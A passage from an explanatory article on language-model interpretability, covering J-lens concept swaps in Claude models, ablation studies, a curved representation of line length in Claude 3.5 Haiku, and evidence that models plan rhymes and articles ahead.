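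Another example is harder to explain in this way. When asked in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), Sonnet answers 大 ("big"), and the J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", Sonnet answered 长 ("long"). Long is not the opposite of small, so uncertainty about the first answer would be unlikely to produce it on its own.

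### Fifty prompts and the order of the steps

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the real intermediate concept. They counted a swap as successful if the answer for the replacement became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

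The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. Sonnet had answered nearly all of these prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when they did this over a wide range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens that Sonnet was already likely to say next, so they did not simply delete the answer. The same ablation hurt Sonnet's performance on school maths problems much more when it answered directly than when it wrote out its working. We would expect this if written steps replace concepts that the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

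The swaps might still have changed the answer directly, without any later step that looks up the number of legs. Spiders and the number eight often occur together in text, so the "spider" vector may contain some of the "8" vector, and the "ant" vector some of "6".

To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer itself at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, or about ten layers in a 60-layer model. If the "spider" vector worked only through a hidden "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth. The model therefore seems to use the spider concept first and produce the number later, as in the chain from the first section.

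This result covers only the successful swaps in Sonnet. If the model sometimes reaches the answer through a direct association, swapping the intermediate concept should often fail, and those prompts would drop out of the comparison. The 17 per cent is good evidence of the order of the steps when the model uses the intermediate concept, but not of how often it does so. The result is also compatible with the inversion that Liu and colleagues found in Llama 3, since they measured when each concept became readable and included prompts where the model may have used a shortcut.

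### Splitting a representation into two parts

The J-lens finds directions that affect what a model says, so we would expect changing them to change the answer. The model could also represent the spider in other directions that work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the J-lens.

The researchers wrote several prompts that hint at the same concept in different ways and ask different questions about it. They averaged the model's activations over these prompts and subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts, which gave a direction for the concept, called a probe. They then split each probe into a J-space part, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance.

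They swapped each part separately in 90 two-hop prompts. In one example, the intermediate concept was China and the replacement was France.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Ordinary J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part clamped | 6% |

The small J-space part was as effective as the J-lens vectors themselves, and more than twice as effective as the much larger remainder.

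The last row tests for a mediated effect, as clamping Texas did in the toy model. The researchers swapped the remainder but held the J-space coordinates of the original concept at their usual values. If later layers normally use the remainder to put France into the J-space, the clamp stops them. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, so the remainder seems to act mostly through the J-space.

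However, clamping also keeps China in the J-space at full strength, so later layers receive one country from the J-space and another from the remainder, which never happens in a normal run. The 6 per cent may therefore partly reflect the J-space overriding the remainder when the two conflict, rather than the remainder having almost no direct effect.

### From 21 to 42 to 49

Arithmetic lets researchers follow more than one intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. A person would work out 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, and finally 42 + 7 = 49.

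At the final token, none of these numbers ranks highly in the J-lens for roughly the first third of the model. All three then rise together and separate at about 71 per cent of the depth. The number 21 reaches the top first, 42 follows about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers.

The order is less clear than the peaks suggest, because 42 and 49 are already rising before 21 peaks. The model may first estimate the rough size of all three numbers, much as Haiku estimated the sum of 36 and 59. If the order is causal, changing the representation of 21 should stop having an effect once the model has computed 42. The researchers checked the order with activation patching at different depths and report that the numbers affected the computation at the same depths where the J-lens had shown them.

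Sonnet can also do arithmetic while writing something else. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Sonnet's output contained only the copied sentence, so these readouts can't be predictions of the next word.

### One format for many later steps

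The model uses "spider" before "8", but this does not explain how the second step can use what the first step produced. Zhang and colleagues' small transformer failed to do this when its layers did not share a format. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the J-space is a common format that earlier computations write in and many later ones can read. They borrow the idea from global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the human brain, but take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

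To test the proposal, the researchers gave Sonnet several prompts about France and, in each, replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that Sonnet then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. The summary argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

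This doesn't quite follow, because the J-lens averages over many contexts. The "France" vector could therefore overlap with several separate copies, and swapping it would change them all at once. The result does show that the computations behind all four answers depend on a direction that the researchers chose without looking at the questions.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions, with 12 possible swaps per question, or 192 swaps in total. Only 76, or 40 per cent, made the intended answer the most likely one.

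At double strength, which means adding V(σ(c) − c) twice, 101 swaps (53 per cent) succeeded. In the numerical example, this leaves −1 of spider and 3.5 of ant, so the extra successes are weaker evidence, as with other strong interventions.

Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. Country names were the most strongly present and the easiest to swap, while number words were the most weakly present and the hardest to swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representations of them may not match the J-lens vectors for number words. Either way, the common format does not cover everything. A later section looks at tasks whose answers don't change when the J-space does.

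The model's weights provide separate evidence. If many later components read from the J-space, its directions should affect them unusually strongly. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified the output directions of ordinary MLP neurons no more than random directions.

Attention heads move information between words. The researchers identified heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and without mixing them up, then switched off the top 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers. At the most affected layers, only 67 per cent of the 25 highest-ranked J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

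The heads mattered much more when the model had to report a concept from an earlier position. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a J-lens vector while Sonnet was reading a question, then asked what thought it had detected. Sonnet named the right concept in 54 per cent of trials with the heads and 9 per cent without them.

These results suggest how a concept gets from the J-space to later steps, but not how it enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified how Sonnet gets from "the animal that spins webs" to "spider". An attribution graph might help explain this.

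### Concepts that don't fit one token

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that a single token can express. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Other concepts may be spread over so many tokens that they are hard to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues expect this limitation to explain some of the failed swaps, and have started to derive vectors for longer words and phrases.

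A list of tokens also leaves out how the concepts are related. If the J-lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can guess that the model represents the spider as having eight legs, but the list would look the same if it only represented all three concepts as relevant. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and can't tell whether these contain noise or something they have failed to recognise.

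### What the average measures

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examine what the averaged Jacobian represents mathematically. Let y be the average of the final-layer activations from the current position onwards. The best linear prediction of y from an activation h, in the sense of the smallest squared error, has the slope

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov is the covariance. Yan and colleagues show that the averaged Jacobian is equal to W* if the activations follow a normal distribution. In that case, the J-lens gives the best linear estimate of what the model will output.

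The average local slope and the slope of the best line can differ a lot when the input isn't normally distributed. For example, a network that computes h³ from a single number h has a local slope of 3h². If h follows the standard normal distribution, the average local slope and the slope of the best line are both 3. But if h is always 1 or −1, the output equals h, so a line with a slope of 1 predicts it perfectly, while the average local slope is still 3.

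This matters for swaps because they are large changes. Near h = 1, a small change in h changes the output by about three times as much. But moving h from 1 to −1 changes the output by 2, whereas a slope of 3 predicts 6. A J-lens vector that is accurate for small changes can therefore be misleading for a complete exchange of two concepts.

In the open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curved functions and from non-normal distributions are both smaller in layers closer to the output. This could explain why readouts in early layers are noisy. Those layers may already represent concepts that the model could put into words, but in a form that a linear map to the last layer can't recover. Gurnee and colleagues also leave this possibility open. However, the proof treats later outputs as a function of one activation, and in a transformer they also depend on activations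 at other positions.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of these pairs connect a position with itself or a close neighbour. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The J-lens therefore mostly shows what a model might say in the next few tokens and at a few important places in the text.

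The researchers then rebuilt the J-lens using only the 20 per cent of pairs with the largest effects. Their score for how often the correct intermediate concept appeared in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1 on average across six kinds of task, but fell slightly on multi-hop questions, from 16.6 to 16.4. Leaving out the effects of each position on itself gave 16.8 on multi-hop questions but lowered the average across all tasks to 15.0. The differences on multi-hop questions are too small to favour any version, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

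### Tests on open models

Along with the study, Anthropic published code for the J-lens and a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can test the method without access to Claude. It also published commentaries by invited experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability.

Adding a word's J-lens vector seems to make that word more likely in a wide range of language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding the vector about halfway through the model made the word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 per cent of the words tested. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where this worked for 52 per cent of words at that depth but 98.7 per cent at a later layer. The average rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects on all the other words was 0.70.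 These tests confirm that the vectors control what a model says, but they don't involve an intermediate step.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, tested intermediate steps in models that process both images and text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and swapped the "Canada" and "Australia" J-lens vectors. The model then answered "Australia" when asked which country the flag represents, but still answered "Ottawa" when asked for that country's capital.

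If the J-lens vector for a country were the representation that later steps use, the capital should have changed too. Huang and Wang suspect that a single word captures too little of a concept, especially when the concept comes from an image and no word for it appears in the input. So they chose 25 tokens, including "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple", whose vectors together best reconstruct what is distinctive about the activation for Canada.

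They also replaced the coordinate swap with another intervention. If h is the activation for the Canadian flag and g is the activation for the Australian flag, the new activation is

h′ = h − Ph + Pg

where P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the chosen vectors for either country. This is an interchange intervention on a small part of the stream. With the sets of 25 tokens, the model answered "Canberra".

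The choice of tokens mattered more than their number. With the same intervention, Huang and Wang changed nearly every answer about capitals using sets of five tokens chosen in this way, but fewer than half using sets of about eight tokens that simply name the country in different forms and languages. They excluded the names of capitals when choosing the tokens, which makes it less likely that the intervention inserted the answer directly.

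They then tested whether the country part was enough to produce the answer, and whether it was needed. To test the first, they inserted the country part from the run with the flag into a run with a plain grey image. With sets of 35 tokens, this recovered about 85 per cent of the correct capitals. To test the second, they replaced the country part in the run with the flag with the corresponding part from the grey image. Most answers stayed correct. The country part was both enough and needed for only 15 per cent of the flags.

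The model therefore seems to have other ways to get from the flag to the capital, perhaps through a direct association or a representation of the country that the chosen tokens don't capture. Huang and Wang repeated the tests with 25 tokens in nine models from three families. In each family, the larger models needed the country part less often.

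## Information that is active but not used for the task

Interpretability tools can find a concept that a model represents but doesn't need for its current task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens study from the previous section, tests for this by giving a model the same text with different tasks. The concept may be readable in every task, even though changing it affects the model's answers in only some of them.

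### One Spanish passage and four kinds of task

The researchers used eight short passages of prose, each in a language that was obvious from the text but never named. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers then repeated each task with a coordinate swap, exchanging the J-lens vector for the true language with that for another language at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped Spanish for French:

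| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a switch of language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If Sonnet had relied on the swapped concept, it should have treated the whole passage as French and answered "No".

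Across the eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the answers to the other two kinds hardly changed. The J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four kinds of task. Someone who only read the J-lens while Sonnet continued the passage could easily have concluded that the concept "Spanish" was making the model write Spanish.

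The continuation task therefore resembles the fork from the first section. The passage activates the concept "Spanish" and also leads to a Spanish continuation, but the continuation doesn't depend on the concept. The swap worked on the other tasks, so it was not simply too weak.

However, the researchers made the swap only at the question, not at the passage's tokens. To continue the passage, attention heads can copy information directly from its Spanish words. They may also be able to detect the French sentence by comparing it with its neighbours, without identifying either language. Repeating the swap at the passage's tokens would be a stricter test.

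### A line length that becomes readable on request

In the second experiment, the concept was not even readable until the task required it. The researchers showed Sonnet eleven passages with line breaks at a fixed width. Sonnet had to continue the passage, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. The swap exchanged each number in the forties for the number twenty higher. The table shows the results for one passage.

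| Task | Positions with a readable number | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Breaks the line at about the right column | Same |
| State the length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | More than 20 | F | S |

In the last task, the number is an intermediate concept, since it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Results for the other passages were similar.

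The swap should have changed 46 to 66, so the answer of 65 is off by one. Sonnet may represent several nearby lengths at once. In another experiment with a line of 40 characters, the J-lens showed 39, 41 and 43 as well as "forty".

The failed swap in the continuation task adds little to the finding that no number was readable. The J-space contained almost no number, so there was almost nothing to swap, unlike in the Spanish passage.

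Sonnet evidently also used properties of grammar and style without having their names in the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Sonnet answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" was not among the top ten J-lens tokens anywhere in the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions. Sonnet also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect was hardly readable.

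### Removing the most active J-lens vectors

To test which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers reused the ablation that had made Sonnet fail nearly all two-hop questions. It removes the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position but keeps those for likely next tokens. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers, and a control removed random directions from the same layers as the medium version.

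The ablation changed Sonnet's predictions much less on ordinary text than on two-hop questions. The predictions that did change often depended on something Sonnet had to infer from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Sonnet still wrote fluently, but its continuations became more generic.

The researchers also tested fourteen tasks. The table leaves out school maths problems with and without written working, which the previous section covered.

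| Almost unaffected by heavy ablation | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | Two-hop questions |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a text) | TriviaQA (trivia questions) |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are acceptable) | Translation |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarising |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
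| | Writing sonnets |

The researchers interpret this as a division between automatic processing, which doesn't need the J-space, and flexible reasoning, which does. They acknowledge that it isn't always obvious which tasks are automatic, and suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. But under that definition, the distinction can't predict the results of an ablation. For example, Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, yet performance fell on TriviaQA, where many questions are about a single fact. Language models have also had a lot of practice with translation.

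Another way of dividing the tasks fits the table about as well. In the tasks on the left, the answer is one of a few options or is already in the text, while in those on the right the model has to produce it. A damaged representation might be good enough to choose between four names but not to recall the right one. Making the trivia questions multiple choice would help distinguish the two explanations.

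A narrower ablation gives some evidence that the damage depends on which directions in the model are disturbed. The researchers asked Sonnet to describe its stream of consciousness while they removed J-lens vectors between 38 and 54 per cent of the model's depth. The descriptions remained coherent but became mechanical and detached. The same happened when Sonnet described the experience of an imagined person. Disturbances of the same size in other directions had little effect. However, later layers amplify J-lens vectors more than random directions, so disturbances of equal size are not equally disruptive.

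### A count stored along a curve

A model that breaks lines in the right place must keep track of their length, even when no number is readable in the J-space. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas example, does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

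One of their prompts has a line width of 50 characters. The last line already has 42, and the expected next word, "aluminum.", would add ten, counting the space and the period, so Haiku should start a new line. To do this, it has to work out the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the space left with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

A linear probe applied after Haiku's second layer predicts the character count from a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, and explains 98.5 per cent of the variation. Such a probe can also work when the count is stored along a curve, just as we can work out how many steps we have climbed on a spiral staircase from our height. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that Haiku stores the count along a straight line, with each extra character moving the activation a little further in the same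 direction.

To find the actual shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens with a count of 1, then over all tokens with a count of 2, and so on up to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between these averages. Within those dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve that looks partly like a helix. This curve is a manifold, a shape that can bend through many dimensions even though only a few numbers, in this case one, are needed to specify a point on it.

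The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing very long vectors or many dimensions. If the counts lay on a straight line with equal gaps, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Layer normalisation would remove much of that difference in length, making neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. Representing the counts as 150 directions at right angles would use many of the residual stream's dimensions.

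The researchers tested whether Haiku uses the curve by moving the activation to a different point on it,

a′ = a − μ(42) + μ(c)

where a is the activation in the aluminium prompt, μ(42) is the average for the true count, and μ(c) is the average for another count c. They did this in three adjacent early layers for the last token, and adjusted the count at the token before it to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku started a new line. Removing those dimensions also harmed its predictions, but the effect was large only where the next token was a line break.

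A representation seems to become useful as its geometric shape forms. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer trained to break lines at a fixed width. Early in training, removing the directions that represent the count had no effect. As the curve representing the count formed, removing them damaged the line-break predictions more and more.

### Comparing two curves

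At the line-break token, Haiku represents the line's width on another curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the count at the current position. The two curves are not aligned for easy comparison in the residual stream, but the query and key matrices of these heads turn them so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The heads then attend strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

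A simplified example with a circle shows why the curve helps. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees, and the head turns the count forward by 16 degrees, or 8 characters. The attention score is then

score = cos(2° × (width − count − 8))

which is highest when 8 characters are left. If the model stored both numbers along straight lines, the score would instead depend on their product.

| Count | Width | Characters left | Product | Score on the circle |
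|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1.00 |
| 102 | 110 | 8 | 11,220 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 110 | 90 | 2,200 | −0.96 |

The product is nearly the same for a line with 8 characters left and one with 90 left. The score on the circle depends only on the difference, so the same head works for lines of any width.

One circle is not very precise, because the score is still cos 16°, or 0.96, with 16 characters left. Haiku's curve has more dimensions and sharper bends, and several boundary heads use different offsets. One head has similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but the others don't, so the heads' combined output distinguishes the two.

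Later layers combine the space left on the line with the length of the likely next word. The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers used average activations to set such a boundary, then tested it on real text. It ranked a position before a line break above a position before another token 91 per cent of the time.

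They also used their account of the mechanism to design a prompt that would disrupt Haiku's prediction of line breaks. Some of the heads that help count characters normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt, these heads attended partly to it, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the probability of a line break more. This supports the claim that Haiku uses these heads to count, although an unusual pair of symbols may also affect the prediction in other ways.

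### Why separate features describe the count poorly

Gurnee and colleagues decomposed Haiku's activations into features and found ten that together cover the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than the name of either feature, which gives only a rough range.

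Adding the comparison with the line width complicates the description. If ten features also covered the width, we would need 100 numbers to describe how the count and width features interact in one boundary head, and 300 for three heads. We would then have to notice that the large numbers connect each count with a slightly larger width. With the curves, we can describe each head as a turn by a certain offset. An attribution graph for one prompt shows even less of this rule. In the aluminium prompt, for example, the strongest interaction was between a feature for a count of 35 to 50 and a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

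Changing one feature at a time can also be misleading. At 50 characters, both of the features above may be active. Removing one leaves a weaker activation that points towards the middle of the other feature's range, rather than removing the count. This weaker activation may not lie on the curve. Moving the activation to the average activation for another count avoids this problem.

The features are also hard to label. The researchers saw dozens related to line breaks, but understood how they differed only after measuring their activity in texts with known line lengths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a partial reproduction with open models, compares position features with their automatically generated descriptions and identifies ways the descriptions fail. The paper reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks, so we can't assume that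 every large model has Haiku's mechanism.

Gurnee and colleagues still consider the features a true but needlessly complicated description. They had first looked for the mechanism using only probes and interventions, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they had not expected Haiku to represent the line width only at line breaks. Dictionaries of different sizes also divided the count into very similar ranges, so the features are not an arbitrary division of the curve. But finding the curve behind them took further work, and this is much harder for concepts that are harder to measure than a number of characters.

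### When a failed swap doesn't mean an unused concept

The curve probably explains why the J-lens shows no number while a model wraps text. Moving along Haiku's curve changes where Haiku starts a new line, but it need not make Haiku more likely to say "forty-two", which is what the J-lens would detect. Haiku also computes the count in its first layers, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise. But the J-lens experiments used Sonnet 4.5, and nobody has shown that Sonnet has the same curve.

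The Spanish passage may involve a similar second representation. Sonnet continued it in Spanish and not French, so something in its activations must have distinguished the two languages. The swap shows that this was not the J-lens vector at the question, but it doesn't show that Sonnet didn't use the language at all.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives direct evidence that a model can represent one property in two ways. The researchers showed Sonnet JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They measured how strongly the J-lens vector for "python" was active, and used a probe to test whether the rest of the activation resembled the activation for real Python code. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each property.

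The instruction typically raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its normal value. Real examples of the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. For past-tense sentences, the probe's value rose by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Changing the J-lens vector can therefore leave another representation of the same property intact. A probe can't show that Sonnet uses this other representation, whereas moving the count along Haiku's curve did change Haiku's behaviour.

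A swap can also fail even when the answer depends on the concept. In the test of common formats from the previous section, 42 of the 48 country swaps produced the intended answer at normal strength, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Sonnet can't answer a question about a number without using the number, so the number-word failures must come from the intervention.

A model may need a concept for one task but not for another. The researchers gave Sonnet 63 sentences that implied a concept without naming it. For a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, they asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector between 38 and 54 per cent of the model's depth had almost no effect when Sonnet was asked for the country described. But when it was asked for a different country, removing the vector made it answer "France" about five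 times as often. Removing the vector for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. If the researchers had tested only the first question, they might have concluded that Sonnet didn't use this early representation of France.

A useful next experiment on line length would be to look for Haiku's curve in Sonnet and change the count there during all three tasks. If the line break, the stated number and its first letter all changed, the readable number would probably be a copy that Sonnet makes from the curve when a question requires it. If only the line break changed, Sonnet would seem to count the characters separately to answer the questions.

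## How a planned rhyme shapes the words before it

When a model writes a poem, the intermediate concept can be a word it won't write until the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Haiku might have improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyming word only at the end, when there might be none that makes sense. Or it might have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads up to it. The researchers expected it to improvise.

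### Candidate rhymes on the line break

The attribution graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break between the two lines, which is a token of its own. Features at the word "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "it". These activate features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" before Haiku has written any of the second line. The candidate features then promote "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

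The order of these activations is certain, because activations at the line break can't depend on later words. But the rabbit features could be a by-product, like Texas in the fork, if Haiku computed the rhyme again at the end of the line.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word Haiku predicted, even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same intervention had no effect at other tokens. The rabbit and habit features are active only on the line break, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. The failure of "green" there is more informative, since it suggests that later computation takes the planned word specifically from the line break.

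The plan also affects the words leading up to the rhyme. In a graph for the word "like", the same rabbit features activate features that are typically active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with the matching word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, Haiku normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

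These experiments show that Haiku can follow a plan, but not how often it makes one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The cross-layer transcoder may have missed some of these features, or Haiku may sometimes write a line without planning its rhyme.

### Two routes to the last word

A plan at the line break can influence the last word in two ways. Attention heads at the end of the line can read the plan directly. The plan can also change the words in between, which then make a particular ending more likely. For example, once Haiku has written "like a starving", the name of an animal is a natural next word even for a reader who has not seen the first line.

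This table gives invented probabilities that the line ends in "rabbit":

| | After "like a starving" | After "a powerful" |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for "rabbit" present | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Plan for "rabbit" removed | 0.2 | 0 |

Removing the plan but keeping the words lowers the probability by 0.7, the plan's direct effect. Keeping the plan but using the words Haiku would have written without it lowers the probability by 0.6, the effect mediated by those words. Removing the plan and letting Haiku write a new line lowers the probability by 0.9, the total effect. The direct and mediated effects add up to more than the total because each route strengthens the other.

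Lindsey and colleagues first changed the plan while keeping the words already on the line fixed, so they measured the plan's direct effect on the last word. They then let Haiku rewrite the whole line to measure the total effect, which includes the plan's influence through the earlier words.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, isolated the part of a planned rhyme's influence that passes through the words before it. They had models write second lines, then removed the first line and the last word and asked the same model to supply the missing word. For example, a model might get "And stood for years, enduring every". If it tends to choose a word with the original rhyme, such as "trick", the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely. Their method includes the same test for lines written while the model is steered towards a different rhyme, to measure whether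 the words then make the new rhyme more likely.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them chose the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that planning is universal in models of this size. However, the first line sets a topic as well as a rhyme. After a first line ending in "night", a model may write about stars, which makes "light" a likely last word even if the model never planned a rhyme.

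### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

The J-lens study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet completed "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight".

The researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for "fight" and "light". After "Prepared to face the", Sonnet wrote "morning" instead of "coming", and the line ended in "morning light". The swap therefore changed a word before the planned rhyme to one that suits the new ending.

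The swap covered every token position, so the result doesn't show whether Sonnet reads the plan from the line break, as Haiku seems to. It also doesn't show whether the last word, "light", followed from the swapped vector, from the word "morning", or from both. Because "morning" and "light" often occur together, the "light" vector may simply make "morning" more likely by association.

### When a future word counts as a plan

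Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning, meaning planning that a model does without writing it down. Suppose the input has n tokens. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept t that

1. causes it to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning), and
2. causes it to write earlier words that prepare for t (backward planning).

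For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already have an Austin feature active at "Texas". If removing the feature stops the model from writing "Austin", the feature meets the first condition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because a model can write "is" without working out the capital.

Under this definition, a probe that can predict a later word isn't enough to show planning. A probe could predict much of the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, but a model doesn't need a plan to continue it.

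Hanna and Ameisen also tested this with stories in which models had to introduce a new animal in the next sentence. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the last token of the prompt. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. The choice of animal may depend on information at several tokens, but the probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of the effect of replacing the activations.

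### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their simplest tasks require planning only the word after next. For example, to choose between "a" and "an", a model has to take account of the noun that follows. The table shows how the models did on the less common form in two of the tasks and on "la" in the Spanish one.

| Task | Example | Answer | Result |
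|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an (accountant) | 14B was right in over 80% of "an" cases; 0.6B and 1.7B always chose "a" |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is (1) | 8B and 14B were right in all "is" cases; 4B was slightly below chance |
| el / la | A Spanish description of an object or animal | el or la (noun) | No model was right in more than 60% of "la" cases |

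The small models often had the information they needed. In the second task, they could compute that one dog was left, but wrote "there are 1 dog" because they did not use the number when choosing the verb, one word earlier.

Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs and find out how the larger models succeed. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active before the model writes "an", and they activate "say an" features, which promote that word. The researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten passages that activated it most.

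Setting these features to zero made correct answers less likely, but only in "an" cases. In "an" cases that a model had got wrong, making the features five times as strong greatly raised the probability of "an". Strengthening random features did not help. The lack of an effect in "a" cases suggests that models produce "a", the common form, by default and need a plan mainly to override it.

The accountant features might also promote "an" directly, because "an" and "accountant" often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, a control that the "morning light" example lacks. The effects were much weaker, and strengthening the planning features lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. The plan therefore seems to work mostly through later features, such as those for "say an".

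Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, and so need no plan to choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning features.

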